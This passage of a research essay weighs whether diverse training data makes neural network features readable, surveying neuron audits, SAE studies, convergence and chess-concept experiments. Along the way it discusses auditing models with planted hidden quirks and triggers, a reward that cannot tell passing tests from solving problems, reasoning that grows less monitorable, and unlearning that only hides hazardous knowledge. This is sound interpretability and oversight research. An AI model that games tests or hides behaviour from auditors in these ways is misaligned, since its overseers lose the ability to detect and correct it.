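- **Integrated data.** The researchers worked a quirk into the varied preference data from one model's original training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret.
- **Source of the examples.** Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on examples adapted from existing data.
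- **Learning from another model.** When a different model learned a quirk from an altered model's answers, the oracle's average accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly.

Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be random variation between runs. But integrated training changed several things at once, including the training objective in some comparisons, so its effect can't be attributed to breadth alone.

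### A clear concept can be a hidden change

The pretraining and fine-tuning results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Park and Li and colleagues measure how well a model represents something present in the input, such as a city or a toxic statement. Minder and colleagues test whether a change learned in fine-tuning is visible when its topic is absent from the input.

If every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. In support of this explanation, Minder and colleagues found that removing the average shift made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

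When web text is added to the training data, a constant shift makes the model worse at predicting text about other subjects, so the model does better if it activates the baking direction only when baking comes up. A shift of size 1 on all 10,000 test texts gives an average difference of 1, but the same shift on only the ten texts about baking gives an average of 0.001, which a researcher who looks only at the average will probably miss. Yet the feature that is active only on baking texts is more interpretable, because the description "baking" predicts when it is active.

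Broader training data could therefore help general concepts form while making a particular change harder to spot. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by scoring the same models on text that triggers their quirk and on text that doesn't. If the explanation is right, mixing in other data should weaken the trace on unrelated text but leave a clear feature on the relevant text. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data, so the test wouldn't require training new models.

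## What each view predicts about frontier models

Training a frontier model costs too much to repeat on narrower data just to compare the features. But each view makes predictions about the features researchers should find in a finished model, and published work on large models bears on some of these predictions.

### Predictions for five cases

The views differ most clearly in five cases. The first two are common concepts, such as negation or Paris, which appear throughout the training text, and rare ones, such as a particular London borough, which hardly appear at all. The third is reinforcement learning on something narrow after pretraining, for example rewarding the model only when its code passes a set of tests. The fourth is widening the network by giving each layer more neurons. The fifth is concepts a model might learn that people lack, such as a regularity in proteins that no scientist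 has noticed.

The table extends each view's assumptions to these cases, most of which its proponents haven't discussed.

| Case | Identifiability theorists | Proponents of the diversity hypothesis | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concepts | A linear probe can read them if they affect the next token and vary separately, but neurons may mix them | Single features that people can describe | Correct outputs, but often fractured concepts |
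| Rare concepts | Recoverable in principle, but poorly from limited data | Harder to read, because the model can memorise a few examples | The most fractured concepts |
| Narrow reinforcement learning | The reward can't separate two goals that always earn the same | New features are hard to read, while reused ones stay readable | More fracture, because the objective is fixed and narrow |
| Growth in width | Better linear recovery until the layer is as wide as the effective latent dimension | Little change unless the data also become more varied | No easier to read, and more to read |
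| Concepts people lack | Recovered as well as any others | General features that people can learn to read | Unreadable, even if automated scores are high |

Each prediction could turn out to be wrong. These observations would count against them:

| Case | Against the theorists | Against the diversity hypothesis | Against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concepts | Probes fail on such a concept although the model predicts almost perfectly | Models trained on narrow text have equally readable features for the same concepts | Editing one feature changes the concept in every context |
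| Rare concepts | Probes read rare concepts as well as common ones, however few the examples | A concept with a few repetitive examples gets a clear feature | A rare concept has one mechanism, which also works in new contexts |
| Narrow reinforcement learning | Runs with different architectures always learn the same one of the two goals | Narrow training creates new features as readable as those from pretraining | Editing one feature switches the new behaviour off everywhere |
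| Growth in width | Linear recovery gets worse as width grows and the tasks stay the same | Widening alone makes features much more readable | Wider models need fewer features to explain each output |
| Concepts people lack | Probes find familiar variables but miss equally influential unfamiliar ones | Experts can't learn to recognise a general feature after studying many examples | People learn the concept and use it to predict the model's behaviour |

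### Olah's conjecture about capability

Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the CoinRun study, had earlier conjectured that interpretability falls, then rises, and then perhaps falls again as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger reported this in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019). In Olah's view, a very simple model, such as a linear regression, is easy to read. A somewhat stronger model has confused concepts that only partly match the world. Near human ability, a model's concepts become crisper and more like people's. Beyond that, its concepts may become increasingly alien to people.

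The middle part of this curve resembles the diversity hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about training data, not capability. More capable language models have usually also been trained on more diverse data, so they are poor evidence for choosing between the two ideas. A program that learns Go by playing against itself would be better evidence, because it can become far stronger than any person within one narrow game. The conjecture suggests that its features may become alien, while the diversity hypothesis predicts readable features wherever positions vary enough. Training a language model longer on the same text would also separate the ideas, because it would raise capability without adding variety.

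The conjecture that readability falls, rises and falls again will fit almost any measurements unless someone specifies the turning points in advance. A fair test would apply one measure of readability to many models from one family and mark where they reach human performance. The conjecture would be wrong about the rise if readability fell steadily up to that point, and there would be no sign of the second fall if readability kept rising far beyond it.

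Some recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding concerns a model's text, so it isn't the second fall that Olah had in mind. A model's activations could become easier to read even as its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

### Are common concepts readable in single neurons?

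The largest recent claims about readable features concern single neurons. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In these preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

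Better tools explain part of the difference. One neuron in the new audit responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

The rest may depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Auditors might disagree about whether this is one job with offshoots or two or three jobs. Chains of association are also easy to find after the fact. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such thresholds and treats it as a rough guide.

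Tigges and colleagues made the claim more testable using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

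The 95% figure is less impressive for neurons that seldom fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would probably flag the right one, but also about 50 wrong ones. A description with this accuracy captures the general subject but would be a poor way to detect rare behaviour.

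Critics also dispute how sparse the neurons are. inneratom-ai point out that Tigges and colleagues left the always-active shared expert subnetwork untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the original rule to about 18%, from 7.8% for the chosen experts alone. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai haven't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

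The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would work on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions that predict behaviour only on ordinary text would be little help with the unexpected behaviour that motivates much interpretability research.

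Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their output in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

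A neuron's effect on the output can be easy to interpret even when the inputs that activate it are not. The automated description of when the "John" neuron fires never mentions John, so a person who relied on it couldn't have predicted the neuron's effect. Still, these results count against a strong sceptical view that common concepts rarely have usable units, as does Arora and colleagues' finding that about 100 neurons can control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

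The results are weaker evidence for the diversity hypothesis. Cammarata's clearest comparison, in an image model, changed the architecture and kept the training data the same. In language models, Cammarata examined networks already trained on broad text, as did Shone and Dunlap. Neither study compared them with similar networks trained on narrow text, so neither can establish that training diversity causes readable neurons. The theorems don't guarantee readable neurons, so they are compatible with the findings but can't explain them.

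According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That could be true even if a high share of neurons are describable, because a person could describe every neuron and still not know how they work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

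### Features shared between languages

Many languages share some concepts, so researchers can test whether a model handles a shared concept with one mechanism or several. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". They traced the answer through sparse features similar to those of an SAE. Features shared across the three languages represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and led to shared features for largeness. Other features represented which language to answer in.

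They then edited these parts separately. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features changed the answer to a synonym of "small" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but kept its meaning. A fully fractured concept would have needed a separate edit for each language, so these results are good evidence against fracture in this case.

They also compared the features active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, but the two models may differ in training data as well as size. Harrasse and colleagues did vary the data in their earlier experiments, and they found similar sharing even when 90% of the text was English. Some exposure to several languages may be enough for a model to develop shared features, and a more even mixture may add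 little.

### Do different models converge?

If broad training leaves fewer possible representations, models trained separately should become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their three explanations is that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that can support them all. The other two are that large networks are better able to find the shared solution and that networks tend to learn simple solutions.

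The multitask explanation resembles the theorems on tasks, but those theorems require the tasks to span the factors, and having many tasks is not enough. Convergence also shows only that models' representations are similar to each other, and a person might be unable to interpret the representation that two models share.

To compare vision and language models, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the closest other pictures in a vision model and the closest other captions in a language model, then counted how many of these neighbours matched. Stronger language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. If each item has ten neighbours in a set of about 1,000, fewer than two of the ten match. Random neighbours would score about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but small. Among 78 vision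 models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. This comparison is based on what the models could do after training, not how many tasks they trained on.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to translate the vectors that one text model assigns to documents into those of another, without using matched pairs. The translations were often close to the true vectors, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92. This would be very hard if the models arranged documents in unrelated ways. But text models are trained on similar text, which may explain part of the success.

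*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. In an extreme case, a linear map from 1,000 independent activations can fit any values on 1,000 test items. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of items. Models still overlapped in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

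The surviving result is compatible with a weak form of convergence, in which models all place cats near dogs but do not share a common set of axes. This is weaker than linear identifiability. A decisive test of the multitask explanation would compare models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data but on different numbers of tasks. Park's experiment with cities came close to this and found that models trained on more tasks were more similar to one another. If similarity did not increase with the number of tasks in large models, even after correction for chance, that would count against the explanation.

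### Rare concepts

A rare concept has little influence on training. If a concept matters once in 10 million tokens, and ignoring it raises the cross-entropy by 5 each time, the average loss rises by only 0.0000005. The theorems assume a perfect fit, so even this small increase would force an ideal model to represent the concept correctly, but a real model may never fit the data that closely.

How often a concept appears can strongly affect whether it gets its own feature in an SAE. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs of three sizes on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. The largest SAE used about 12 million features, so the threshold was roughly one mention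 in 12 million tokens.

This threshold is a property of the SAE rather than the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A missing SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a rare concept badly.

The model's own neurons may follow a similar pattern. Toy models suggest that common features tend to get dedicated neurons while rare ones share them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples in language models of neurons dedicated to one concept and of concepts stored in superposition. This pattern fits all three views, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

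A better experiment would keep a concept's frequency fixed and vary its contexts. Researchers could train one model on 10,000 mentions of an invented town in ten repeated sentences, and another on 10,000 mentions that are each in a different sentence. The diversity hypothesis predicts a clearer feature in the second model. If the feature were equally clear in both models, frequency alone would explain the result. If the second model needed a different mechanism for each kind of sentence, the result would favour the sceptics.

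### What a narrow reward can determine

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here p₀ is the pretrained model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If code earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and β is 0.5, the odds of passing code over failing code rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds between two programs that both pass stay the same.

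Unlike the reward in CoinRun, this one specifies probabilities. But if the programs that pass the tests are exactly those that solve the user's problem, the reward is the same whether the model learned to solve problems or to pass tests. More prompts of the same kind won't help. Adding programs that pass without solving the problem, and giving them no reward, would separate the two goals, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

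Evidence about models' internals comes mainly from studies of fine-tuned models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had hidden triggers, and others had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training. The paper found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, and that examining the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

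This fits the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that reused features stay readable. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave a visible trace on unrelated text. But short fine-tuning changes a model much less than a long reinforcement learning run might. Researchers could write descriptions of the neurons before such a run and test them afterwards. If the descriptions were still accurate, the new behaviour would probably combine existing features. New neurons that were just as easy to describe would be harder for the hypothesis to explain, because it predicts that narrow training data shouldn't produce them.

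Shone and Dunlap also examined attempts to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In those models, the change that hides the knowledge may be easy to find while the knowledge itself, which is more important, remains.

### Wider networks can be clearer and still take longer to read

The capacity theorem suggests that widening a network will improve linear recovery if the network was too narrow for its tasks. But widening may have little effect on readability. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1, an image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

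A researcher can't determine which kind of car is present from a neuron that fires for any kind, so the narrower network has lost information about the individual factors. But the label "car" still describes the neuron well. A network can therefore be too narrow for the theorists' guarantee to apply and still be interpretable.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) distinguishes neurons from the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In a big enough network, neither would need it. Her view predicts that width should help most in the residual stream, which studies of single neurons don't measure.

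The sceptics' prediction about workload has better support. Among 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models within each dense family need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3, but only 1.4-fold in Granite. Looking at all 286,000 neurons for a single token, at one second each, would take a person more than three days without a break.

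These models also differ in depth, so the figures don't isolate the effect of width. The increase also doesn't show that individual neurons are harder to interpret. In a larger model, a person may understand each part more precisely but have to look at more parts, and AI agents could do much of that work.

### Concepts that people don't have

Automated descriptions of neurons are least useful for concepts without names. They have to use existing words, so an unfamiliar concept may look like a strange mixture of familiar ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of representations that a model can report and use flexibly, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Their method identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, so it can't determine how much of the remaining processing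 uses concepts that people lack and how much is routine.

Chess gives more direct evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself. They kept concepts that appeared to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

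The study was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. It also selected for teachable concepts, which leaves out the ones most likely to be alien. But it is evidence that a concept can be readable even if people don't already have it. The result fits the diversity hypothesis better, since self-play positions vary enormously, although AlphaZero trained only on chess. The grandmasters learned from examples instead of a written description, so a test based only on automated descriptions could have missed what they learned.
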